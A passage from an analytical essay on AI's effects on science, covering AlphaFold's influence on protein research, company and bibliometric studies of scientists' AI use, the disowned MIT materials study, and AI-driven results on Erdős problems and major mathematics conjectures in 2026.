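A relative rise also doesn't show that biologists did more research overall. AlphaFold could have led to extra research, or biologists could have switched from solved proteins to unsolved ones. The number of recorded papers per protein fell in both groups, by about 39% for solved proteins and 29% for unsolved ones, probably in large part because curators take years to add papers to the database.

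It is also unclear how much of the shift AlphaFold caused. If it increased the number of papers about unsolved proteins by 35%, about a quarter of the 2024 papers on them would exist because of it. Yet only about 2% of all protein papers that year cited any of the three main AlphaFold papers. Papers about unsolved proteins were about 50% more likely to cite one, which supports Hill and Stein's explanation, but the share that did was still far below a quarter. Hill and Stein suggest that many people use the predictions without citing them. Some researchers could also be following up earlier papers that used the predictions. But the gap is large enough that something else may have contributed to the shift.

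### Patents and drugs

Companies appear to use research that builds on AlphaFold, but no more than they use other recent advances in structural biology. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found that patents were 23% to 34% more likely to cite AlphaFold-related research than ordinary structural biology, and that other recent advances had a similar advantage. Clinical articles were about twice as likely to cite papers linked to AlphaFold, but no more likely to cite the work of researchers who used AlphaFold. A citation in a clinical article doesn't mean that a patient received a new treatment.

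Hill and Stein counted published tests of whether small molecules act on particular proteins, an early step in drug development that comes long before clinical trials. They found no significant shift by 2024 towards proteins with newly predicted structures.

This result is weaker than it sounds. The estimate is close to zero, but its margin of error runs from a fall of about 22% to a rise of about 34%, so an effect as large as the average one on basic research could have gone undetected. Drug companies also keep many of their tests secret.

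There are still good reasons to expect drug research to take longer. Companies have plenty of proteins left to try, since approved drugs act on only about 15% of an estimated 4,500 suitable ones, but they often lack evidence that a protein matters in a disease. Researchers already knew that HIV needed a particular enzyme when the enzyme's structure was published in 1989, so chemists could use the structure to design drugs that block it. For many proteins in AlphaFold's database, biologists now have the structure but no reason to want a drug. The increase in papers about how these proteins contribute to disease may eventually provide some of those reasons.

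### Working to the edge of the AI

In *A Quest for AI Knowledge*, Gans (2025) explains why only very capable AI might lead scientists to explore further from what is known. He models scientific questions as points on a line, where nearby questions tend to have similar answers.

Suppose scientists know a drug's effects at doses of 10 mg and 50 mg. They can estimate its effect at 12 mg fairly well and at 30 mg less well. In the model, the uncertainty is

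d(X − d)/X

where X is the distance between the two known points and d is the distance to the nearer one. This gives 1.9 at 12 mg and 10 at 30 mg. People act on an estimate only if they are confident enough in it. AI removes the uncertainty between known points, provided they are not too far apart, but can't predict what happens at 100 mg.

Scientists in the model earn more when their discoveries help people make better decisions. Imagine that without AI, they would do best to test a dose 40 mg above the highest known one. Some made-up numbers illustrate the three ways in which AI could change that choice:

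| Widest gap AI can fill | How far ahead scientists test |
|---|---|
| 5 mg | 40 mg, as if AI did not exist |
| 30 mg | 30 mg |
| 60 mg | 60 mg |

In the middle case, scientists become less ambitious because a result 30 mg away lets AI answer every question in between, but a result 40 mg away doesn't. Gans calls this "working to the AI" and considers it efficient because people can use everything up to the new discovery.

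The new proteins that structural biologists solved were closer to known ones. Mohnen and Gans think this is because predictions make some first experiments less worthwhile, and their explanation fits the data better than the theory's middle case. The middle case would fit if AlphaFold's limits depended on how close a protein is to a solved one. But Mohnen and Gans found that AlphaFold's confidence hardly depends on this closeness and depends strongly on how many related sequences the protein has, so moving towards solved proteins is not the same as moving towards the edge of what AlphaFold can predict.

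Other biologists moved the other way, towards proteins that nobody had solved. AlphaFold's confidence scores are about as high for these as for solved ones, so their response looks more like the case of highly capable AI. Both findings can be true because they concern different people. A predicted structure competes with the work of someone whose job is to find structures, but someone who wants to know how sperm recognises an egg can use it without having to determine the structure themselves.

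The change in structural biology could still cause problems later, because today's experiments provide training data for future models. Solving a strange new fold could help future AI systems, but that benefit goes to others rather than to the laboratory that does the work, so laboratories will tend to solve too few such folds. Public money could correct this. Between 2000 and 2017, the American Protein Structure Initiative targeted proteins from families with no known structure, at a cost of roughly $66,000 to $138,000 for each one it solved.

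### Why proteins came first

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) attributes progress in predicting protein structures to much more computing power, much more data and better learning algorithms. The data were by far the most expensive of these, since 100,000 experimental structures at $100,000 each would cost $10 billion. In *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough*, the blogger couteiral estimates that the computing needed to train AlphaFold 2 would cost about $80,000 at 2026 prices. That excludes DeepMind's salaries and failed attempts, but the data still cost far more.

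DeepMind got these structures free because biologists had been sharing them since the 1970s, and journals later required researchers to deposit a structure in the archive if they wanted to publish it. Other scientists had sequenced the related proteins that AlphaFold needs. CASP gave everyone the same target and a test that was hard to cheat. Few other fields have all of this. A model that predicted which proteins to block to cure a disease might be more valuable than AlphaFold, but it would have to learn from comparatively few human trials, which measure different things in different patients.

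Protein prediction met Hassabis's three conditions for AI to succeed. It also held up a whole field, as Innovation Growth Lab's *AI and science are colliding how will they fuse* points out. But solving even such a problem may speed up the rest of the field only moderately. In Benjamin Jones's model of bottlenecks, with θ at −1, making a tenth of research tasks free speeds up research by 23%. Hill and Stein measured a similar relative rise in papers, although part of it may come from scientists switching to other proteins rather than working faster.

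### Old data, new results

Before 2021, biologists already had all the kinds of information that AlphaFold 2 uses: sequences, experimental structures and ways of comparing them. But they could not get accurate shapes from this information at AlphaFold's scale. AlphaFold is therefore strong evidence that AI can get more value from existing discoveries, though much of that value was in data rather than in the published conclusions that Swanson searched.

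The predictions also gave biologists new information about millions of proteins, which they have used to make further discoveries. This supports the claim that AI can speed up basic research whose results others apply, although so far the people applying them are mostly doing basic research themselves. The predictions do not show why a protein chain folds as it does, and researchers still do not fully understand why the network works so well.

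AlphaFold provides less evidence about depletion. Mohnen and Gans think first structures were already becoming rarer before AlphaFold because researchers had solved many of the easiest proteins, which is what depletion would look like. AlphaFold then made some of the harder proteins easier to solve by giving experimenters a starting structure where they had none. It also let other biologists investigate hundreds of thousands of little-studied proteins without waiting for anyone to solve their structures.

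## What surveys and publication records show about AI in research

AlphaFold is one tool in one field. To learn how AI is affecting science as a whole, researchers have surveyed scientists, analysed AI companies' records and searched tens of millions of published papers. These sources measure different things. A biologist who saves a day a week might use it to write another paper, which might contain no discovery. Researchers now have a lot of evidence about time saved and papers published, but very little about discoveries.

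### Seven hours a week

*AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combines a sample of about 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised models, and a survey of more than 600 scientists. Most of its authors work at Google, Google DeepMind or MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

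The Gemini sample covers users of all kinds over two weeks in April, according to Axios' *Google* (2026), so only part of it concerns science. The researchers used software to remove personal and educational uses, keep occupations where research is common, and then pick out the research itself. People in scientific jobs made up a larger share of Gemini use than of employment. Nearly half of the surveyed scientists said they used some form of AI every day. Respondents used specialised models about as much as coding assistants, but for predicting, classifying and generating data in their own fields.

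On average, the scientists estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, and they put most of that time back into research. Someone who works 45 hours a week would then do what used to take about 52 hours, or 16% more work. That gain is useful but far smaller than the tenfold speed-up Amodei expects from much more capable AI.

Scientists also reported that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown and that they spent a lot of time checking AI's output, as the bottleneck models predict. Suppose a laboratory thinks of 12 hypotheses a year and tests 10. If AI doubles the number of hypotheses and testing stays the same, the backlog grows by 14 a year instead of 2. The laboratory can still benefit by choosing the best 10 from 24 rather than from 12, but only if it can tell which are best.

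The survey also found a tendency towards safer questions. AI may help more with these questions, or scientists may prefer them because the answers are easier to check. Either way, some of the time saved may go into less ambitious research.

### What scientists ask ChatGPT to do

OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed messages from 1,819 academic scientists who had free access to ChatGPT. The scientists sent 580,186 scientific messages between August 20 and September 22, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026). Reading and learning made up 27.7% of the average scientist's messages, and writing and communication another 26.9%. Only 0.4% asked ChatGPT to carry out a piece of research from start to finish.

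About 68% of the scientists used ChatGPT to develop research ideas, but they usually brought the idea or question themselves. The Chinese technology site Zhidongxi's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026) gives the breakdown:

| What the scientist asked for | Share of messages about ideas |
|---|---|
| Help with a specific question that the scientist supplied | about 35% |
| Improvements to an existing idea | about 36% |
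| A proposal for what to research | about 23% |
| Unclear | about 6% |

Liao and colleagues found that scientists who were still exploring often asked ChatGPT what to investigate, while those developing a specific question usually brought their own. ChatGPT therefore has some influence over what scientists study, but researchers can't tell how much from the messages. Liao said nobody yet knows how many AI-generated ideas end up in finished papers, according to *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (Xu Yue, 2026), a Chinese article based on *Nature*'s coverage.

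OpenAI also surveyed 251 of the scientists, who estimated that the same work would take 1.9 times as long without AI, averaged over eight kinds of task. The figure was 2.83 for writing software and 1.35 for research administration. The average could be consistent with the estimated saving of seven hours a week. Someone who spends eight hours a week on work that would take 15 hours without AI saves seven hours and is about 1.9 times as fast at that work.

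Both figures are people's estimates of their own productivity, which can be badly wrong. In a 2025 trial by the evaluation group METR, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. AI tools have improved greatly since then, but people probably haven't become much better at judging how much time the tools save them. The most common difficulty in OpenAI's survey, named by 45.4% of respondents, was the time spent checking and correcting output. Anyone who forgot to count that time would have overestimated the gain.

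In the survey's most quoted result, 98% of the scientists expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. Asked to imagine an important discovery that would take ten years without AI, 72% expected AI to bring it forward by at least three years. These figures are forecasts by people who like the product, not measurements of discoveries. More than half of the reasons they gave were about doing research tasks faster, and only 23% were about finding more promising questions.

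Scientists may also not be using AI on the steps that slow them down most. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) is based on about 207,000 research sessions with its Claude models. Its main finding, according to Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), is that scientists use AI most where it already performs well, not on the problems they call hardest. Heavy use therefore doesn't show that AI is removing bottlenecks.

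### Companies studying their own products

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all sell the tools these studies describe, and benefit if universities believe that AI makes scientists more productive. All three economists who led the Google study work for Google or Google DeepMind. Shan, Chatterji and Liao co-wrote the OpenAI study. Shan works for OpenAI, Chatterji works for both OpenAI and Duke University, and Liao, at Berkeley, is a paid contractor for OpenAI.

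Who took part may affect the results more than any bias in the analysis. The scientists in OpenAI's sample had applied for expanded access to ChatGPT, and some then volunteered for a survey about AI. Scientists who had tried AI and given up on it were unlikely to apply or volunteer.

Outsiders can't easily check the results because the companies keep users' messages private. OpenAI's researchers sorted the messages with software instead of reading them, which protected the scientists' privacy but meant nobody checked the categories against the messages. The reports of backlogs and checking are probably the most trustworthy findings, since the companies had little reason to exaggerate them.

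### Forty-one million papers

Published papers offer evidence that doesn't depend on company records or on people's estimates of their own work. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. *Nature* published the study in 2026.

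The researchers trained a language model called BERT to identify papers that used AI from their titles and abstracts. They trained it first to distinguish papers in eight well-known AI journals and conferences from a random sample of other papers, and then again on a longer list of AI publications. It identified 310,957 AI papers, or 0.75% of the total. Experts also labelled 1,320 papers by hand, three experts to a paper. Against those labels, the model scored 0.875 out of 1 on a test that penalises both missed papers and false alarms.

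That score is good, but AI papers are so rare that even a small error rate matters. If the model wrongly flagged 0.25% of the other papers, about a third of the 310,957 papers it flagged would be mistakes. Including these non-AI papers in the AI group would tend to make the differences between the groups look smaller than they are.

The study also provides little information about chatbots. The most common methods it found include neural networks for analysing images and principal component analysis, a statistical technique that dates from 1901. It would count a chemist's use of ChatGPT to write a paper only if the title or abstract showed it. Few authors disclose such help anywhere in a paper, according to Sebastian Porsdam Mann, an ethicist quoted by Xu.

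The main results compare people and papers that use AI with those that don't:

| What Hao and colleagues compared | Result with AI |
|---|---|
| Papers a scientist publishes each year | 3.02 times as many |
| Citations a scientist receives each year | 4.84 times as many |
| Years before a junior scientist leads a project | 7.33 instead of 8.70 |
| Range of topics in a batch of papers | 4.63% narrower |
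| How often papers that cite the same work also cite one another | 22% less |

AI papers also had 19% fewer authors on average, mostly because they had fewer junior scientists. Fourie reports the opposite about team size, so the evidence on whether AI lets scientists work in smaller teams is mixed.

### Do scientists publish more because they use AI?

If a study counts anyone who has written at least one paper using AI as an AI user, its AI users will tend to have published more than other scientists, even if AI didn't help them at all. Suppose every paper has a 2% chance of using AI, whoever writes it. A scientist with five papers then has about a 10% chance of being counted as an AI user, and a scientist with 50 papers has about a 64% chance.

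Well-funded laboratories are also more likely to have the computers to run AI and the staff to write many papers. Hao and colleagues compared scientists whose early careers were similar, found that the advantages of using AI remained, and concluded that AI itself contributes to the difference. But scientists who start out alike may still diverge for other reasons, and those who go on to publish more will have more chances to use AI. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect. AI probably helps scientists publish more, but its effect is much smaller than the threefold difference in papers.

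### How the narrowing was measured

To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues turned each paper into a list of 768 numbers, much as the Lawrence Berkeley group did with words. They treated the numbers as coordinates on a map where similar papers lie close together. They then repeatedly compared batches of AI papers with batches of other papers from the same field, measuring how wide an area of the map each batch covered. The AI batches covered a smaller area in all six disciplines, and in more than 70% of over 200 smaller fields.

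The 4.63% figure shows that AI papers are closer together than other papers. The study's abstract describes it as a narrowing of science as a whole, but the figure doesn't show that. AI papers are under 1% of the total, so science could be covering as many topics as ever. It would narrow only if scientists wrote AI papers instead of papers on more varied subjects. Some of the closeness may also come from shared vocabulary, since two papers that both describe training a neural network will look somewhat alike even if one is about tumours and the other about bacteria.

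The 22% figure is based on citations. Papers that build on the same earlier work often cite one another, as people in a new field respond to each other's results, but they do so less when the earlier work used AI. Hao and colleagues interpret this as less engagement between scientists. They describe the result as "lonely crowds" around popular topics, and found signs that some of these papers duplicate one another without their authors knowing.

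Another explanation is that many AI papers offer a method. If a cancer researcher and a plant scientist both use the same image-recognition tool, they will both cite the paper that introduced it but have no reason to cite each other. The study also found that the papers citing an AI paper cover a range of topics 3.46% wider than those citing a non-AI paper, which fits this explanation.

### Looking where the data are

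Hao and colleagues think AI draws scientists to subjects with plenty of data. Most AI methods learn from examples, so a scientist with 100,000 labelled images can train a good model, while one who studies the origin of life has almost nothing to train on. If AI papers bring more citations and faster promotion, ambitious scientists have a reason to choose data-rich subjects. The easily found ideas in those subjects would then run out sooner, while those in other subjects remained. In the study, scientists' use of AI on a topic was closely related to how much data was available, but almost unrelated to the topic's funding or earlier impact.

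But the same pattern would appear even if no scientists had changed subject. Those who already worked with large data sets would be the first to use tools made for such data, so AI papers would cluster in data-rich fields from the start. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to follow scientists before and after they began using AI and compare them with similar scientists who didn't.

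AI can also have the opposite effect when it supplies data instead of requiring it. AlphaFold gave biologists predicted structures for proteins that hardly anyone had studied, and research shifted towards those proteins. AI's effect on which topics scientists study may therefore depend on the kind of AI they have.

In *When AI Meets Science*, Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026) looked at a larger set of 227 million works, including social science and the humanities. They used a language model to find the sentences in each abstract that describe the methods, which helps separate research that uses AI from research that only discusses it. They too found that AI research was concentrated in a few topics and more likely to be cited than other research. Outside computer science and some other physical sciences and engineering, it was also more likely to be retracted.

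### Unusual papers on similar subjects

In *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026) analysed over a million papers and reached a more favourable conclusion. They called a paper creative if it was both novel and highly cited. AI papers were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely than others to be in the top tenth for creativity, a large difference given that only a tenth of all papers can qualify.

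They measured novelty by unusual combinations of earlier work and by new phrases. Papers that applied an existing AI tool did best on combinations, while those that adapted AI to a particular problem did better on new phrases. This suggests that ready-made AI tools are mainly helping scientists recombine what is already known, which supports the claim that AI can get more from existing discoveries.

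Ding and colleagues' result can be true even if AI papers cluster. If 1,000 scientists each apply the same kind of neural network to a different disease, every paper may combine a method and a disease that nobody has combined before, but the papers will look much alike. The measure also includes citations, so AI papers score somewhat higher because AI is fashionable.

Language models may narrow the range of ideas in another way. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) reports a study in which language models generated ideas from recent preprints and 6,749 of the preprints' authors rated them. Models that don't reason before answering produced many similar ideas, while reasoning models produced a wider range. No model proposed, without prompting, that an effect might not exist, although such hypotheses can save other scientists from wasting years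 studying a nonexistent effect.

The scientists themselves preferred ideas that resembled their own, and cared more about whether an idea was likely to be true than whether it was new, so the tilt towards safer questions may come partly from people choosing the safer suggestions. Evans also reports that in 39 million papers from 2010 to 2025, claims of no effect became much rarer and ideas less varied after ChatGPT appeared. Other things changed at about the same time, such as the end of the rush to study COVID-19, so ChatGPT may not be the only cause.

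Funding could reinforce the trend. Ding and colleagues cite evidence that grant proposals written with AI were less distinctive but more likely to win money from the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research.

### Could AI slow science down?

In *Could AI slow science?* (2025), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that AI could make every scientist more productive and still slow science as a whole. They start from what they call the production-progress paradox, in which the number of papers has grown exponentially but progress has not kept up. Universities reward scientists for publishing a lot, and AI makes it much easier to write papers without necessarily making breakthroughs easier.

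Extra papers can do harm because scientists have limited time to read. Suppose a field publishes 1,000 papers a year, 20 of them important, and people can study only 200 closely. If they choose at random, they will find four of the important ones on average. If AI raises the total to 3,000 papers and the important ones to 30, the same readers will find only two on average, even though more important papers exist.

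Errors would make the problem worse. Kapoor and Narayanan have catalogued a common mistake called leakage, in which information from the test data gets into the training data. For example, if scans of the same patient appear in both sets, a model may recognise the patient instead of the disease and look far more accurate than it is. Their review found leakage in more than 600 papers. When they corrected the errors in research on predicting civil wars, complex models no longer outperformed a much older statistical method.

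They also worry that scientists will understand less. A model can predict well without anyone knowing why, so scientists may keep using it instead of looking for a better theory. Ancient astronomers predicted the planets' positions fairly well while believing that everything circled the Earth. A tool that improved their predictions might have made that belief last even longer.

All of these concerns have good replies. The number of papers began growing faster than scientific progress long before modern AI, and depletion of easily found ideas could explain much of the gap. If so, the growth in papers may be a symptom of slow progress rather than its cause. AI can also help people choose what to read. In the example above, readers would again find four important papers if AI made them just twice as good as chance at picking them. AI can also check code and calculations for leakage, although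 a reviewer who hands a manuscript to a chatbot may only add errors. More than a quarter of the scientists in OpenAI's study used AI to assess manuscripts, which many journals restrict or forbid.

Prediction is often valuable even without understanding, as with DeepMind's hurricane forecasts. It can also lead to understanding, as when AlphaFold helped biologists study how sperm and eggs join.

Kapoor and Narayanan are right that gains for individual scientists needn't add up to gains for science, but they haven't shown that AI is slowing science overall. The higher retraction rates are a warning about quality, though they may partly reflect businesses that sell fake papers choosing AI because it is fashionable. The essay dates from July 2025, and its argument depends on people still doing the reading, checking and understanding. It would apply much less to AI systems that could do reliable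 research by themselves.

### A study that MIT disowned

Discoveries are harder to count than papers, because people have to agree on what qualifies as a discovery and then confirm each one. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) notes that the list of experimentally confirmed AI discoveries "remains short". Such a list leaves out results in mathematics, which are confirmed by proof rather than experiment.

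For a few months, one study seemed to have measured AI's effect on discovery directly. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, posted a paper about an American company with more than 1,000 researchers. The company had supposedly given its materials scientists an AI tool in random order, so comparing teams with and without it would show its effect. Researchers with the tool reportedly discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product innovations, according to The Decoder. The paper seemed to show that AI helped at every stage from basic discovery to use.

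Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* reports that *The Economist* and *The Wall Street Journal* covered the paper, the European Central Bank and the research service of the US Congress referred to it, and two leading MIT economists praised it. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, economists thanked in the paper, then took concerns about it to MIT. In May 2025 the university announced that it had no confidence in the data or findings, according to MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record*. MIT asked the journal considering the paper and the website hosting it to withdraw it. Privacy law prevented MIT from publishing the details of its review.

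The paper's figures aren't evidence either way about whether AI helps materials scientists. The case shows how easily a convincing number can spread when outsiders can't examine the data. The paper didn't name the company, so readers couldn't easily ask whether the experiment had happened. A more reliable study would give AI to randomly chosen laboratories, name them, and wait to see how many of their discoveries other scientists could reproduce.

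## Mathematics in 2026 as a test of depletion

When progress in biology slows, the cause may be a shortage of good ideas or just slow experiments. Mathematicians don't run experiments, so it is easier to see in their field whether faster research uses up the easy ideas. According to Terence Tao's *Math 2.0* (2026), proofs are well suited to AI because mathematicians agree on what counts as a complete proof, nobody needs laboratory equipment or new data to write one, and an enormous amount of earlier work is available in digital form. AI companies therefore worked on mathematics before fields that lack these advantages.

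Computers can also check proofs. The programming language Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. People still have to check that the Lean statement matches the original problem, but they no longer have to trust whoever wrote the proof.

Checking matters because language models' false proofs read as confidently as their true ones. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians started a challenge called First Proof, giving AI systems ten problems whose solutions the mathematicians had found but not published. According to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, one of the eleven said that the models produced a solution 90% of the time, but another mathematician found most of the solutions circulating that week bogus. In a second round, thirty expert referees had to read 39 submissions.

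### Old answers to Erdős's questions

Many of the problems AI has solved come from Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed thousands of questions and offered cash for answers to some. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that lists more than a thousand of these questions. Some are central to their fields, and others are curiosities that few people had looked at.

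In October 2025, Mehtaab Sawhney of Columbia University noticed that problem 339 looked too easy to still be open. He asked ChatGPT, which pointed him to a published solution. Sawhney and a colleague at OpenAI then used ChatGPT to find solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11. By February 2026, AI had helped reclassify about 100 problems as "solved", mostly by searching the literature. In at least two cases, a model had written an original proof with little human help.

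The rediscovered solutions support the claim that AI can get more from existing discoveries. Some come close to what Swanson called undiscovered public knowledge. Google's Gemini, for example, found that an offhand remark in a 1981 paper had solved problem 1089 without its author realising. But these solutions can't show whether ideas are running out, because people had already found the ideas.

New proofs were much rarer. One team ran an AI system on all 353 Erdős statements that volunteers had translated into Lean by then, and it settled nine of them, or 2.5%. It unambiguously solved only four, or about 1%. Bloom has written that many of the Erdős problems solved by AI were obscure and needed only straightforward changes to well-known techniques. Up to this point, the record fitted the view that AI solves only easy problems.

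On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that, for a set of points on a flat surface, the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than the number of points. Noga Alon of Princeton called this "arguably the best known problem" in discrete geometry, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. The model used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem, as Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports.

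### Epoch's controlled test

Announcements like this don't show how often AI fails. Tom Adamczewski, of the research group Epoch AI, and Bloom therefore built a test with a fixed set of problems and a fixed budget, which they describe in *FrontierMath Erdős*.

Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open on the website. They were the ones that seemed most difficult and interesting, and a solution to any of them had to be worth a paper in a high-level journal if a person had written it. Each AI system had one attempt at each conjecture, with $300 and 72 hours to prove or disprove it in Lean. The systems had no internet access, but could search copies of 476,000 mathematics papers.

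A then-unreleased version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%. The other four systems, two earlier OpenAI models and two of Anthropic's Claude Fable models, solved none. At Astra's success rate, one solution costs about $10,000, which is cheap for an important open problem.

Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra more attempts, often with more money, and it solved three more problems. One was problem 1, which Erdős posed in 1931. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection of numbers has a different sum. Both {1, 2, 4, 8} and {3, 5, 6, 7} qualify, but the largest number in the second set is smaller. Erdős asked how small the largest number can be, and conjectured that for a set of n numbers it is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. In the best example people had found, it was about 22% of 2^n. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that it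 can fall below any fixed fraction of 2^n if the set is large enough.

The rising cost per solution looks like depletion. The main test cost roughly $20,000 and produced two solutions, at about $10,000 each. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000 and produced five, so the other three cost about $67,000 each. Astra solved problem 74 in all six of its attempts, once for $47, but completed 172 attempts at 56 other conjectures without solving any. Adamczewski and Bloom changed the set-up as they went, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they suggest that one system working on one list soon runs out of problems it can solve cheaply.

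Better models work against depletion. Slightly older systems had solved nothing on the same list, so some of the problems that Astra solved easily had been out of reach shortly before. In the idea production function, a better model raises *a*, the number of new ideas a given effort yields.

### The autumn of 2026

Better models kept arriving, and the problems they solved became more important:

| Date in 2026 | What AI solved or helped to solve |
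|---|---|
| May 20 | The unit distance conjecture |
| July 19 | The Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, about when polynomial maps can be reversed |
| August 1 | Ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science |
| September 8 | The Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem |
| October 6 | 372 problems, not all of them completely |
| November 20 | The Riemann hypothesis |

In the Navier–Stokes problem, mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth or can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite. OpenAI announced its result on September 8, according to *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026). Its 10,000 agents had found a proof that blow-up can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The night before, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had released a result on the related Euler equations, as Buckmaster recounts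 in *Mathematics is a subject for the young* (2026). On November 20 the two released a proof, written with a lot of help from AI, that blow-up can happen with no outside force, according to Tao's "Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity".

OpenAI's October release was much broader. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 722 papers on 372 problems, of which 63% were solved completely and 27% in special cases. Lean had fully checked the proofs for 42%. OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14. Nearly all the results came from a single agent with a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Leech and colleagues estimate that each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 on average.

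One October result, which took far more computing than the rest, concerned the Riemann hypothesis. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied a function whose zeros, the inputs for which it equals zero, determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. He conjectured that all the zeros that matter have a real part of exactly 1/2. The October paper proved that none has a real part above 7/8. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, settled the full hypothesis on November 20 using internal Claude models. A Lean version followed, according to *Math* on the news site AIAIAI.FYI.

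The October result is much weaker than the Riemann hypothesis. There are about 280 trillion primes below 10^16, and mathematicians have a formula that predicts this number. The October result limits the formula's error to roughly 100 trillion, while the Riemann hypothesis would limit it to roughly 100 million.

### Does AI take only easy problems?

In *AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet*, Schneier and Rafi wrote in August 2026 that AI models were nowhere near as capable as experienced mathematicians. They thought most of AI's results so far were either counterexamples to statements people had been trying to prove, or came from applying known techniques to problems where experts had not tried them.

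The autumn results are harder to describe this way. Only 21% of the October results were counterexamples. People had also tried very hard to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years and carried a $1 million prize. Calling it easy would mean calling any problem easy once AI had solved it, and then no result could count against the claim.

A fairer test is whether the solutions needed new ideas, and the evidence on that is mixed. The October paper on Riemann's function describes its main contribution as making two existing methods work together, which is recombination. But Sahai (2026) says in *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians* that AI systems are already producing beautiful new ideas and doing far more than impressive calculations. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that experts may need a long time to tell a new idea from a repackaged one, and that even a famous problem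 can be solved by a small change that everyone had missed.

AI failed at most of the problems it tried. In the October exercise, OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, and the model made progress on about 9% and completely solved about 6%. But its successes were not mainly on obscure problems, and they included 90 of the 500 that an AI-made ranking rates as most important. If OpenAI tried all 500, its model made progress on 18% of them, compared with about 8% of the rest. Importance is not the same as difficulty, but the top-ranked problems are usually the ones that the most people have already tried.

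A problem can therefore be hard for people and easy for AI, or hard for both. Tao says that most problems at the frontier remain unsolved even after massive computation. AI is probably solving the problems that are easiest for it, and as models improve, these include more of the problems that people found hardest.

### Counting solutions over time

A count of solved problems could show whether AI is speeding up mathematics as a whole or only changing who solves problems first. *Q* (2026), which tracks the pace of discovery in several fields, collected such counts up to August 2026. Ben Green, a mathematician at Oxford, keeps a list of about 100 open problems. People solved just under two of them a year from 2019 to 2025. In roughly the first seven months of 2026, two were solved and a third was half solved, with AI involved in two of the three. That is somewhat faster, but such small numbers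 are weak evidence.

The number of combinatorics papers posted to the preprint site arXiv rose from 377 in January to 743 in July. As in other sciences, more papers don't necessarily mean more discoveries. *Q* stops before the largest results, so it almost certainly understates the acceleration over the whole year.

*Q* also contains two good examples of depletion from before modern AI. One is the Open Problems Project, a list of 78 problems in computational geometry. People had solved 13 by 2010 and only four more by August 2026. Some problems may be late additions, but we would expect this pattern if people solved the easier ones first.

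The other example is multiplying two square tables of numbers, each with n rows. The method taught in schools takes about n³ steps. Methods that need a smaller power of n are faster in theory, and by 1990 mathematicians had lowered the best proven power from 2.81 to 2.38. Six further improvements between 2010 and 2024 lowered it by a total of 0.0024. Mathematics as a whole kept advancing because people turned to other questions, which works only as long as good ones remain.

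### Are good problems running out?

In a series of posts on September 8, Tao (2026) argued that people are now using up good open problems without replacing them, and he worries that there won't be enough. Anyone can invent a problem whose answer would teach nobody anything, such as finding some absurdly distant digit of pi. Tao compares mathematicians to a country surrounded by ocean that runs short of drinking water.

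Faster solving would use up the good open problems only if each solution suggested fewer than one new good problem on average. Suppose there are 500 such problems and each solution suggests one more on average. The supply stays at 500 whether people solve 20 a year or AI raises that to 200. But if only half of the solutions suggest a new problem at the faster rate, the supply shrinks by 100 a year and runs out in five years.

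Tao gives a reason why that number could fall. The most useful problems are a little too hard for existing methods, so working on them shows what is missing. In the nineteenth century, Ernst Kummer proved only some cases of Fermat's last theorem, but the ideas he developed helped create modern algebraic number theory. To pick such a problem, mathematicians need to know roughly where existing methods fail, and Tao (2026) says that AI has made this much harder to judge. AI has solved many problems in some areas, but the boundary between what it can and can't do is unclear, partly because the technology changes so fast and partly because companies don't disclose their failures. A list of the roughly 3,600 problems on which OpenAI's model made no reported progress in October would help mathematicians find good problems.

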